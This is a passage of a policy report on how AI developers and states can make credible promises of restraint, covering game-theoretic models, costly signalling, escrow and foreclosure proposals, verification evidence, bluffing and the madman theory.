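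Trust may even increase the eventual temptation to break a promise. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy who has secret information about her target and wants to appear ignorant. She leaves the information unused for a while, and the target grows less guarded. That makes the information more valuable to her, until she uses it and reveals that she had it. In the same way, if a rival believes a pledge and slows down, the pledger could gain a larger lead by breaking it.

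If the players can choose how much is at stake in each round, they can give a patient opportunist a reason to behave well for now by leaving the larger prizes for later. In Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay's *Starting small to communicate* (2020), an adviser informs a decision-maker who may secretly want something different, and a single biased decision ends the adviser's trust for good. When the possible conflict of interest is large and the decision-maker's initial reputation is poor, the best arrangement for both starts with small stakes and raises them over time. The greater the conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow.

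The instalments in Schelling's Red Cross example are equal, but AI development looks more like a series of growing ones, since each generation of systems tends to be worth more than the last. Nobody schedules these increases, though, and an unexpected advance could make one release worth more than everything developers expect to follow.

### Can resolve alone bind a promiser?

So far this report has assumed that the promiser reconsiders its promise whenever it is tempted to break it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent has to do this, and the disagreement matters most when no later penalty can deter the promiser from breaking its promise.

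In a 1978 paper on nuclear deterrence, Gregory Kavka pointed out that a government may have excellent reasons to intend to retaliate, because the intention prevents an attack, but no good reason to retaliate once attacked. He argued that a fully rational and moral agent could not simply adopt such an intention, and might have to make itself less rational or less good to have it. His 1983 toxin puzzle has the same structure. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill for a day. She may not use a side bet like the one Schelling's house buyer made. The money is paid in the morning, so by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that she can't form the intention, because she already knows this at midnight.

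A developer that wants its rivals to hold back first is in her position. It benefits if they believe it will hold back at the decisive moment, and it has already gained that benefit by the time the moment arrives.

David Gauthier gave a more hopeful answer in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. A straightforward maximizer does whatever benefits them most at each moment. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes a constrained maximizer as someone disposed to act morally towards people who have the same disposition. Constrained maximizers make agreements with one another that they would refuse to make with a straightforward maximizer, so they do better overall. Gauthier concluded that it is rational both to acquire the disposition and to act on it afterwards.

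Parfit (2001) points out that people would do even better to seem trustworthy and break their promises whenever that benefited them. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" to keep up this deceit, because they sometimes reveal their true intentions while negotiating.

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs set out earlier show how translucent a developer must be for this reply to work. Suppose a rival holds only if it judges the developer trustworthy, and its judgement is correct with probability *t*. A trustworthy developer holds, and gets 3 if the rival judges correctly and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3*t*. An opportunist releases, and gets 1 if the rival judges correctly and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 − 4*t*. The trustworthy developer therefore does better if *t* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If releasing alone is worth 50 instead of 5, *t* has to be above about 96 per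 cent. A degree of translucency that makes trustworthiness the better strategy in ordinary business may therefore be far too low for a decisive choice.

Gauthier's second step faces a different objection, that a useful disposition can still lead to irrational acts. In an example from Parfit's earlier book *Reasons and Persons*, a man threatened by a robber takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though it makes him act irrationally. Sceptics also ask how anyone would acquire the disposition. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* calls this the most doubted part of Gauthier's theory and notes that he specified no mechanism.

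Edward McClennen tried to justify following through on a plan without appealing to a special disposition. In his *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, a resolute chooser adopts the best plan available and then carries it out because it was the best plan. Someone who reconsiders at every step can't get the gains that depend on others expecting him to follow through, so he does worse by his own standards. Critics answer that when the time comes to follow through, the chooser already has those gains and need only decide what to do next.

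In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier narrowed his claim. He now thought it rational to carry out a plan only if the agent still expects to do better than if it had never adopted the plan. A promise that worked usually passes this test, but a threat that failed does not. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose pledge persuaded its rival to hold gets 3 by keeping its word, compared with 1 if neither had held. If the rival went ahead anyway, keeping the pledge yields 0, so Gauthier's agent may drop it. The agent may also drop the pledge if keeping it would give the rival a decisive lead, since the agent would then have been better off without the pledge.

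Even if resolute agents are rational, a rival still has to find out whether it is dealing with one. A company's resolve also depends on particular people, who may leave. The closest practical equivalent of Kavka's self-alteration is to give the decision to people who would find breaking the promise unthinkable, and make them hard to replace.

### Promises that others can read

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz modelled the extreme case of readability, in which each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf and each program can read the other's code before choosing. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge trace the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard.

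Suppose two developers face the prisoner's dilemma only once, and each submits a program with the instruction "hold if the other program is an exact copy of this one, and otherwise release". Both programs hold, and each developer gets 3. A developer that submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program releases. Neither can gain by changing its program, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even without future rounds or reputations. Tennenholtz proved that the same method can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself.

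But this equilibrium is easily upset, because two programs that do the same thing but differ by one space will release against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does, so that two programs that act the same get the same treatment.

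In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple program of this kind. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, it holds without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. The small chance of holding without looking keeps two such programs from simulating each other for ever, and the chain stops after a hundred runs on average. An opponent that always releases gets 5 one time in a hundred and 1 the rest of the time, or 1.04 on average, while one that holds gets 3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round.

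Cooper and colleagues suggest that such models can also describe "mutually transparent institutions", but an AI company is only partly transparent. Rivals can read its published safety policy, but directors and executives make the decisions after arguments that outsiders don't hear, and they can change the policy after rivals have read it. In Tennenholtz's model, by contrast, the program that the other side reads is the one that runs. A company also has honest reasons to keep some deliberations private, such as protecting trade secrets, so a rival can't treat secrecy as proof of bad intentions.

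Organisations have some devices that work in a similar way. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two examples, legal contracts in which each side's duty to perform depends on the other's, and sellers' promises to match any competitor's price. A price-matching promise removes a competitor's reason to cut its price, because the cut would win it no customers. A developer could similarly bind itself to hold a system back until a rival releases a comparable one, as the copying player did in the Hold and Release game. Software might eventually do better, as *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could be much better at making their inner workings legible to one another and at making complex conditional commitments. That would help rival developers only if they let such a system control the release and could check that none of them could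 override it.

### Who is still watching afterwards

Even after a choice that is decisive between two rivals, a company usually still has to deal with staff, customers, investors, courts and regulators, all of whom may penalise it for breaking a promise. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) note that broken promises can leave employees aggrieved and damage morale, and that advertising shapes what customers expect. A laboratory that depends on a few hundred sought-after researchers could be harmed more by their departure than by its rivals' distrust. If enough of them refused to work on a system, the laboratory might be unable to release it.

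The promise-keeping condition shows how heavy these penalties must be. Suppose a company would make an extra $20 billion by releasing a system it had promised to withhold. If *d* is 0.9 and the relationships are secure, the company keeps its promise only if the breach would cost it at least $20 billion ÷ 9, or about $2.2 billion, every year from then on. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the relationships will end, the breach has to cost $4.7 billion a year. If the relationships are secure but staff and customers forgive the company after three years, it has to cost $8.2 billion in each of those years. An immediate and certain fine of $10 billion would halve all three figures. If the company thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of paying that fine, the fine counts as $2 billion.

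Some audiences may reward a developer for breaking its safety promise, and those rewards offset the penalties imposed by others. Customers often want the more capable product, and investors may prefer a company that doesn't let a competitor get ahead. A rival that counts on public outrage to keep a developer honest should weigh that outrage against the sales the developer would gain by breaking its promise.

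Penalties of this kind can also matter when a decisive lead is possible, provided that they apply whether or not the attempt to win it succeeds. In the earlier example, a lead was worth 30 and rivals' trust was worth 9. At a 25 per cent chance of success, the developer expected to gain 7.5 and lose 6.75, so it broke its promise. A court penalty of 1 would be enough to make it keep its promise. At a 50 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 15 and the expected loss of trust is 4.5, so the penalty would have to be at least 10.5.

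Courts and regulators can impose such penalties only while they have power over the company. A commercial lead, however large, would normally leave a firm subject to its own country's law, but a lead that let the firm ignore that law would remove both the penalty and the need for rivals' trust. Governments are harder to penalise because few courts can enforce a judgment against a major power, and shifts of power between states add further difficulties. Staff, customers and judges can therefore give a rival good grounds to believe that a company will withhold a particular product, but much weaker grounds to believe that a company or a state will stop short of a system that it expects would let it escape any penalty.

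## What a costly signal can and cannot prove

When no later penalty will hold a developer to its word, a rival can still look at what the developer gives up now. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how such a sacrifice can be informative. In his model, employers can see a job applicant's education but not their ability. Even if education adds nothing to productivity, as Spence assumed, it can reveal ability if able applicants find it easier to get, because there may then be an amount that only they think is worth the effort. He confined his analysis to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, so it suits a young laboratory whose rivals can learn little from its record.

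Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a signal is more credible the greater its net cost (the cost minus the benefits) to a dishonest sender. The signal may cost an honest sender very little.

Suppose a pause costs a developer 6 in lost revenue. A cautious developer expects 5 in harm to itself from releasing the system, perhaps through lawsuits after an accident, so its net cost of pausing is only 1. An opportunist expects no such harm and loses the full 6. If rivals' trust is worth 3 to either developer, the cautious one gains 2 by pausing, while the opportunist would lose 3. Only the cautious developer pauses, so rivals that see a pause know the developer is cautious.

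Now suppose trust is worth 8 to the opportunist, because it plans to release while its rivals wait. The pause costs as much as before, but the opportunist now gains 2 overall by pausing, so both types pause and rivals learn nothing from it. To interpret a sacrifice, a rival has to estimate what an opportunist would gain by being believed, which is much harder than counting lost sales.

A longer pause may restore the signal. If a developer waits twice as long and loses 12, the opportunist would lose more than it gains from trust, so it no longer pauses. But the cautious developer must still be willing to pause. If the extra time spares it another 5 of harm, its net loss is 2, less than the 3 it gains from trust, and it still pauses. If the first half of the pause was enough to fix the fault, its net loss is 7, and neither type pauses for that long.

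Outsiders can also misjudge how much a developer gives up by sending a signal. A developer whose system isn't ready loses nothing by announcing a pause, and it has no reason to disclose this. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes the opposite danger, that a signal costly enough to be hard to fake may keep its sender from competing successfully. A cautious laboratory that would go bankrupt if it lost 6 can't send the signal.

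### Four ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can send a costly signal. They can tie their hands by raising the penalty they will face for breaking a promise or backing down from a threat. Or they can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) credits this distinction with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. Tying hands can change what a leader will later want to do, whereas a pure sunk cost doesn't affect the later choice and can help only by revealing what the leader already wanted.

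In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two cases differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Varying these separately gives four kinds of cost, Fearon's two plus installment and reducible costs. Installment costs come later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are incurred now, but the sender can recover them by doing as it said. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives AI examples of all four.

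| Cost | When the promiser pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | None | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

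Anthropic delayed releasing Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product, and the CSET brief's case study of language model companies classes this delay as an installment cost. By Spence's condition, the delay was informative only if a careless company would not have found it worthwhile. Anthropic gave up early sales, but it could also expect to gain a reputation for caution, which is valuable to a company that wants to recruit safety researchers. It could not recover the lost sales by being careful later, so the delay in itself gave it no new reason to hold back the next model.

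Most real signals combine several costs. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally. Construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) shows that mobilising troops is a sunk cost that also ties hands, because it improves the chance of winning a war. A laboratory that builds a large testing centre similarly spends money upfront, commits itself to paying the staff, and would attract unwelcome attention if it closed the centre.

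Quek tested how 1,707 American adults, recruited online, reacted to each kind of cost. All read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each participant was told about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

| Average credibility rating | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
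|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost raised credibility only when the country could get its money back by doing as it said. For the other three kinds of cost, ratings were slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though the differences could easily be chance. Even a high installment cost did not make a threat clearly more credible than a costless one. The results suggest that a small cost usually adds little credibility, but they are weak evidence about AI pledges because the subjects were judging a threat, had nothing at stake, and knew nothing about the country's motives.

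### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

The best-known way to tie one's hands is to create audience costs, the political or commercial penalty for being seen to break one's word. A president who publicly threatens war and then backs down looks weak or incompetent to voters. A president who really means to fight can stake any amount of reputation on the threat, because the penalty only follows backing down, but a bluffer risks a heavy loss. Some scholars have argued that democracies can signal their intentions better than other states because elections expose their leaders to this penalty.

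Yoder gives several reasons why tying hands often doesn't work for a promise to hold back. Voters who distrust a foreign rival are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to that rival, especially if their own country gains. Allies might object, but only if they dislike the change of policy, and their objection matters only if they could realistically leave. Yoder also cites Fearon's view that tied hands work less well over long periods, since leaders and circumstances change. Estimates of the penalties for broken assurances vary across survey experiments.

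Many signals of restraint also harm honest senders. A state that reduces its army to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, whereas a state that builds up its army to show resolve becomes stronger. Similarly, a laboratory that pauses to reassure its closest competitor also falls behind every other competitor, including those that never noticed the pause. If this deters honest laboratories from sending strong signals, they will send weak ones, which opportunists can copy with little loss.

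A company has one advantage over a government here, since its staff and customers may punish a breach that voters would forgive. But Rosenstock notes that different audiences can interpret the same signal differently, and investors may take a pause as a sign that the product is in trouble.

Rivals may also be unsure why a developer is holding back. Yoder's example of unclear motives is China's push for control in the South China Sea, which could reflect national identity, natural resources, or a wish to control shipping routes. The United States cares far more about shipping than about the islands themselves, so China has reason to stress identity whatever its real motive. Similarly, a developer that withholds a model from the public while its own researchers use it can truthfully call itself cautious about releases, but a rival that fears losing the research race learns almost nothing from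 that.

### A rival that can strike first

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, if it acquired AI that gave it a decisive strategic advantage, could convince adversaries that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival. They stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible. An adversary that feared it enough might still start a preventive war, attacking now to stop the United States from becoming too strong.

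Their model has two players. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. The game has three steps:

1. State A chooses how large a signal, *m*, to send.
2. State B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game.
3. If B has waited, A obtains its decisive advantage and either uses it against B or refrains.

In a war, each side loses *c*. If A uses its advantage, B loses *V*_B, which is more than *c*. An aggressive A gains *V*_D from dominating B, while a restrained A gains nothing. If A does not use its advantage, both sides get 0. The four kinds of signal differ in when A incurs *m*.

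| A's payoff | B attacks | A dominates B | A refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | −*c* | *V*_D − *m* if aggressive, −*m* if restrained | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −*c* − *m* | *V*_D − *m* if aggressive, −*m* if restrained | −*m* |
| Installment cost | −*c* | *V*_D − *m* if aggressive, −*m* if restrained | −*m* |
| Reducible cost | −*c* − *m* | *V*_D − *m* if aggressive, −*m* if restrained | 0 |

Suppose the loss from war is 10, B's loss from being dominated is 100, and an aggressive A's gain from dominating B is 60. If A ties its hands with a penalty of 50 for breaking its promise, an aggressive A would still gain 10 by dominating B, so the promise is worthless. With a penalty of 60 or more, even an aggressive A has nothing to gain. Both types then send the signal, B waits, and A refrains. B still doesn't know which type it faces, but it doesn't need to, because both will behave the same way.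 In general, the penalty *m* must be at least *V*_D, the value of domination to an aggressive A.

Tied hands can't reveal A's type in this game, because an aggressive A would copy the signal. It would be attacked and lose 10 if it sent no signal, whereas after copying the signal it can always refrain later and get 0.

Sunk costs are a worse signal of restraint. A restrained A will pay at most 10 to prevent a war that would cost it 10. An aggressive A would pay up to 70, since it avoids the same war and also gains 60 from domination. An aggressive state would therefore pay any price a restrained one would, and gain more from doing so, which is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. And because A can't recover the money whatever it does next, paying doesn't weaken its reason to dominate B. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs can hold back an aggressive state,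 as tied hands can, if they are at least as large as its gain from dominance.

Patell and Guest find that separation becomes possible if an aggressive A also fears that B might catch up while A leaves its advantage unused. Let *r* be the loss A assigns to this risk. Copying the signal and then refraining now gives A −*r* instead of 0. If *r* is at least as large as the cost of war, and the penalty is at least *V*_D + *c*, an aggressive A would rather face a war now than tie its hands. In the numerical example, *r* must be at least 10 and the penalty at least 70. Only the restrained type then signals, so B identifies the aggressive state and attacks it. The added fear can make separation possible with tied hands and reducible costs, but not with sunk or installment costs.

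All this assumes that B is certain A will get a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think that real adversaries would doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether it would want to use it against them. With the payoffs above, B attacks only if it puts the chance of being dominated above 10 per cent, because it loses 10 by attacking and 100 by being dominated. If B thinks each of the three conditions is 50 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the combined chance is 12.5 per cent and B attacks. If a modest signal lowered the probability of the third condition to 30 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 7.5 per cent and B would wait. A signal too weak to settle A's intentions may therefore be enough to prevent a war, provided that B's estimate was already close to 10 per cent.

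### When power or intentions change

State A, like a developer with a decisive lead, may be able to disregard penalties once it has its advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add that a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. If A's new power let it escape half of any penalty, the penalty in the example would have to be set at 120 for A to bear 60.

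Good conduct is also less informative when the actor expects to become more powerful. Yoder recalls that in the early 2000s China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order. American observers still couldn't conclude much from this, since a China with hostile aims would also have cooperated while it was weaker, to keep growing. Threats remain informative, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will be more willing when it is stronger. A laboratory that expects to pull ahead in two years is in the same position as the rising state, and its competitors can reasonably give less weight to its restraint today.

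Intentions can change as well as power. In the type shift problem, a state that sincerely sends a signal of restraint has turned aggressive by the time it gets its advantage, perhaps because a new government has taken office or because the prospect of dominance has tempted the old one. Let *p* be the probability of such a change. B loses *c* by attacking and expects to lose *p* × *V*_B by waiting, so it waits only if

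*p* ≤ *c*/*V*_B

With *c* = 10 and *V*_B = 100, B tolerates at most a 10 per cent chance of a change of heart. At 3 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would exceed that limit in the fourth year, before many governments leave office. If B's survival were at stake and it expected to lose 1,000 instead of 100, it would tolerate at most 1 per cent.

The formula applies only if the penalty doesn't restrain the newly aggressive state. If the penalty still exceeded everything that state could gain, it would refrain anyway, and B could wait whatever the value of *p*. So the limit matters most for promises that rest on the character of the people in charge, such as appointing officials with a long record of restraint, one of the measures Patell and Guest discuss.

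### Escrow, foreclosure and automatic penalties

If losing its reputation isn't a large enough penalty for breaking a promise, a state might create a larger one. Patell and Guest consider having the United States place valuable assets in escrow with an independent third party and forfeit them if it breaks its promise. This is a reducible cost, and in principle the state can make it as large as it likes.

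It is hard to decide when the third party should return the assets. If it returns them on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until after that date to act. Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to use AI chips as the assets. The United States could house many of its chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise, and would never need to return them.

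Choosing the amount is just as hard. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive state may be politically impossible, and one that Congress would accept may matter less as AI makes the country richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive state might also use its new power to take the assets back. The third party could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, which would force the aggressor to strike two targets at once. This helps only if the third party notices in time.

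Foreclosure guarantees would avoid the question of price by removing the option to dominate. A state might build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when the operator asks. If an adversary could be sure that such a guarantee worked, it would need no theory about the other side's motives. Patell and Guest list several reasons why it couldn't be sure:

- Developers don't yet know how to make AI systems refuse reliably.
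- An adversary would need to know both that the systems it could inspect were safe and that there were no hidden ones.
- A system that refused to attack anyone might still help invent weapons that other forces could use.
- It might also help to build a successor without the restriction.

Developers could deal with successors by making each system refuse to help build an unrestricted one. But they would have to fix the system's goals so firmly that the goals would be difficult to correct later, and many safety researchers think the ability to correct a system is essential. Special hardware might instead limit what AI chips could do, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that such hardware could take several years to develop.

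An automatic penalty would leave a state able to break its promise but make doing so ruinous. In one toy example, a switch cuts the power to important military data centres when sensors detect that the country has launched a first strike. A partial precedent is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. If somebody can stop the penalty, as the Council could, a sufficiently powerful state may find a way to make them do so. But without any way to stop it, a false alarm could be disastrous, and an enemy might try to cause one.

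False alarms also expose an honest state to the device's penalty. With a penalty of 60 and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, a state that never broke its promise would still expect to lose 0.6 a year for as long as the promise lasted.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept these mechanisms today, and they don't present them as ready for use. For the near term, they propose combining weaker measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave and giving Congress more say over the use of force. The wording of a law on the use of force would matter. One past war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a swift attack by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition. New rules about such weapons could also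 alarm an adversary, who might infer that the weapons would soon exist.

The combination seems most useful when an adversary is wavering. If an adversary is convinced that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, even Patell and Guest expect that a credible promise would need technical breakthroughs.

### Evidence as an alternative to sacrifice

Rivals who see a costly signal infer a developer's intentions from what it gave up to send the signal. They could instead ask for direct evidence of what the developer is doing. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues for developing such evidence urgently. He says developers and states will cut corners on safety if they can't tell whether others are doing the same, and that finding out would give everyone more room to be careful.

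Under Brundage's demanding standard, outsiders should have high confidence that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or let others steal the means to cause one, and that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. They should also have high confidence that it isn't planning deliberate harm, and that they would see any change of plan early enough to respond.

A promiser whose intentions might change (the type shift problem) can still reassure its rivals if they would find out in time to respond. In Patell and Guest's model, B has to decide now because it has no later chance. Suppose instead that B has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a change of heart in time, and that it loses 10 whether it responds now or later. B then loses 55 on average from a change of heart instead of 100, so it can tolerate an 18 per cent chance of one. If B would spot four changes in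 five, it can tolerate a 36 per cent chance.

Getting this evidence is hard because AI has many uses, and because the information that would reassure a rival may also expose trade secrets or weaken security. Brundage proposes tracking large stocks of computing power, paying whistleblowers who report false claims, and running pilot projects like the experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions. He concedes that military forces may sometimes prefer to look dangerous, and that convincing others may mean giving up more freedom of action than a developer or state will accept. His proposal also still needs costly signals, because good monitoring can show that a developer is pausing today, but whether it resumes next month depends on its incentives.

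### How a developer's case differs from a state's

A company can use some of these devices more easily than a government can, because courts can hold it to a contract. It could deposit a bond with a trustee and forfeit the money if it released a system before an agreed test. The bond would have to be about $20 billion to deter a breach worth that much. The company could hardly take the money back by force, but it could persuade the trustee to cancel the arrangement unless outsiders had a legal right to the money. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet.

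A state that distrusts its rival's promise may have to consider war, while a laboratory that distrusts a competitor's promise can just carry on with its own work. If the laboratory would lose 1 by carrying on, and 20 by stopping when the competitor breaks its promise, it will stop only if it thinks the chance of a breach is 5 per cent or less. If it gains by carrying on even when the competitor keeps its promise, as in the prisoner's dilemma, no proof of the competitor's restraint will persuade it to stop.

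The signals of companies and states are also hard to separate. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that surpassed human players at the board game Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. The Pentagon has since made AI awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A foreign government may therefore give little weight to one company's pause if it thinks Washington could turn to another. A president's promise of restraint is also weak evidence of what private laboratories will build. CSET suggests that commitments are more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages, but warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments and may have interests that conflict with those of their home country.

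## Bluffing and deliberate unpredictability

A bluff is a promise, threat or warning made by a player who does not mean it or does not believe it. A rival that can't tell an honest pledge from a bluff still has to decide whether to act on it, and that decision depends on how common bluffs are. Bluffing does not require a gullible audience, since poker players bluff against opponents who fully expect it.

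### How many bluffs an audience will tolerate

*Elements of Game Theory (2015)* points out that a bluff exploits something the other player can't see, so bluffing is impossible in chess, where both players see everything. The mathematician John von Neumann used simplified versions of poker to show that the best strategy includes bluffing, even against a perfect opponent.

Suppose a poker player is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and her opponent's hand is somewhere in between. The pot contains $100, and she may bet another $100. Her opponent can fold, which gives her the pot, or match her bet, in which case the better hand wins everything. If she bet only with the unbeatable hand, he would always fold, and she could win the $100 pot by bluffing whenever her hand was worthless. If she bet every time, half her bets would be bluffs, and he would make money by matching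 them all.

In equilibrium she bluffs just often enough that he does equally well by calling and by folding. Let *P* be the pot, *B* the bet and *q* the share of her bets that are bluffs. When he calls, he wins *P* + *B* from a bluff and loses *B* to a good hand, so

*q*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *q*)*B*, which gives *q* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*)

When the bet is the size of the pot, bluffs make up one third of her bets. She bets with all her good hands and half her bad ones, and he calls half the time, so a bluff breaks even. In 1950 Harold Kuhn solved a three-card version in which players bet one chip into a pot of two. The formula gives one quarter for that bet, and in Kuhn's solution a player with the middle card who faces a bet is up against a bluff one time in four.

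In poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, but a rival that trusts an honest pledge may gain along with the pledger. Say the rival gains *w* by trusting a true pledge and loses *l* by trusting a false one. If a share *s* of pledges are bluffs, trusting them is worthwhile when (1 − *s*)*w* is at least *sl*, or

*s* ≤ *w*/(*w* + *l*)

With *w* = 1 and *l* = 4, the rival will tolerate bluffs in up to 20 per cent of pledges. In the earlier stag hunt, *w* and *l* were equal, so the limit was 50 per cent.

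Occasional bluffs help a poker player when she has a strong hand, because her opponent would never call her bets if she never bluffed. A false safety pledge has no such benefit for honest pledges and only makes rivals less willing to believe them.

In the earlier population of 40 committed developers and 60 opportunists, the 20 per cent limit allows ten false pledges alongside the 40 true ones. If pledging doesn't reduce their payoff, all 60 opportunists pledge and the rival trusts nobody. Now suppose a false pledge lowers an opportunist's payoff by 1 and being trusted raises it by 4. If the rival trusts one pledge in four, opportunists do equally well by pledging and by staying quiet. In equilibrium, exactly ten of them pledge. The risk of being distrusted keeps the number down, as the risk of being called limits bluffing in poker.

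Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, studied a detector that sometimes raises an alarm when a sender deceives. They found that catching more lies encourages honesty more than avoiding false alarms does, but that deceivers sometimes benefit from a very accurate detector.

This could happen if, for example, 30 of every 100 pledges are false and a rival trusts pledges only when at most 20 per cent of them are false. At first, the rival trusts none. It then acquires a test that flags 80 per cent of false pledges and 10 per cent of true ones. That leaves 63 true pledges and 6 false ones unflagged, so about 9 per cent of the unflagged pledges are bluffs. The rival now trusts all of them, including the 6 bluffs it would have rejected without the test.

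### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat to cause a disaster on purpose is not credible if the disaster would ruin both sides. Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of disaster instead, which he called a "threat that leaves something to chance."

Suppose a rival would gain 10 by racing ahead and lose 200 in a disaster. If racing brings a probability *r* of disaster, the rival expects 10 − 200*r*, which is negative once *r* exceeds 5 per cent, so a 6 per cent risk is enough to deter it. If the threatener would also lose 200 in the disaster, its expected loss from creating this risk is 12, compared with 200 from causing the disaster for certain. It may well accept an expected loss of 12 to stop the race.

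Such a threat is believable partly because the expected loss is smaller, and partly because the threatener never has to choose the disaster itself. It only has to take a step after which neither side fully controls events. Schelling's example was the small American garrison in West Berlin, which could not have held off a Soviet attack, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made a wider war hard to avoid. The risk also has to be hard to remove. If the threatener could easily end the danger whenever it became serious, the rival would expect it to do so.

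A race to build AI could create a risk of this kind. A developer may threaten to answer a rival's release with a hurried one of its own, or to restart after a pause unless others join in. Both threats rely on the rival's fear of an accident, but a cautious developer may fear an accident more than its rival does. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent expects to lose 40 by carrying out the threat, while a confident rival that puts it at 1 per cent expects to lose only 2.

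The 5 per cent figure assumes that a rival loses nothing by backing down. If the rival fears that the other side will use the time to gain a decisive lead, leaving it with a loss of 100, it will keep racing unless the risk of disaster exceeds 55 per cent. A threat to punish racing therefore works much better when combined with a believable promise not to exploit restraint.

### The madman theory

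A leader can also create risk by seeming capable of anything. The "madman theory" holds that enemies give in to a leader they think unstable, because he might carry out a threat that a sensible person would not. Early theorists of nuclear strategy explored the idea, and Richard Nixon promoted it. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019) distinguishes leaders who seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally from those who seem not to weigh consequences at all. An enemy can bargain with the first kind if it knows what he wants, but a threat does little to deter someone who doesn't consider what will happen to him.

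By contrast, a cool-headed leader who puts soldiers in the path of an attack makes his response easier to predict, because he leaves himself fewer alternatives. In Kellogg Insight, Sandeep Baliga similarly contrasts Nixon, who thought a reputation for unpredictability was the best deterrent, with Schelling, who understood that consistent behaviour works better.

McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, ran the first large statistical test of the theory. She used news reports to measure each leader's reputation for madness, and compared this with what happened in military disputes between states. She later found an error in one variable and published revised results in a correction (2020).

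She looked first at deterrence, using 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders. Contrary to the madman theory, states were more likely to start a dispute with a leader they thought mad, especially if the leader's reputation for madness was strong. This result held up under many checks, including leaving out American news sources and controlling for how often each leader had recently started disputes himself.

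She then examined 759 disputes that had already begun. The target responded with military threats or action of its own in about 42 per cent of them. Targets resisted more often when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation for madness made no clear difference on average, but it helped leaders whose country had less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military strength.

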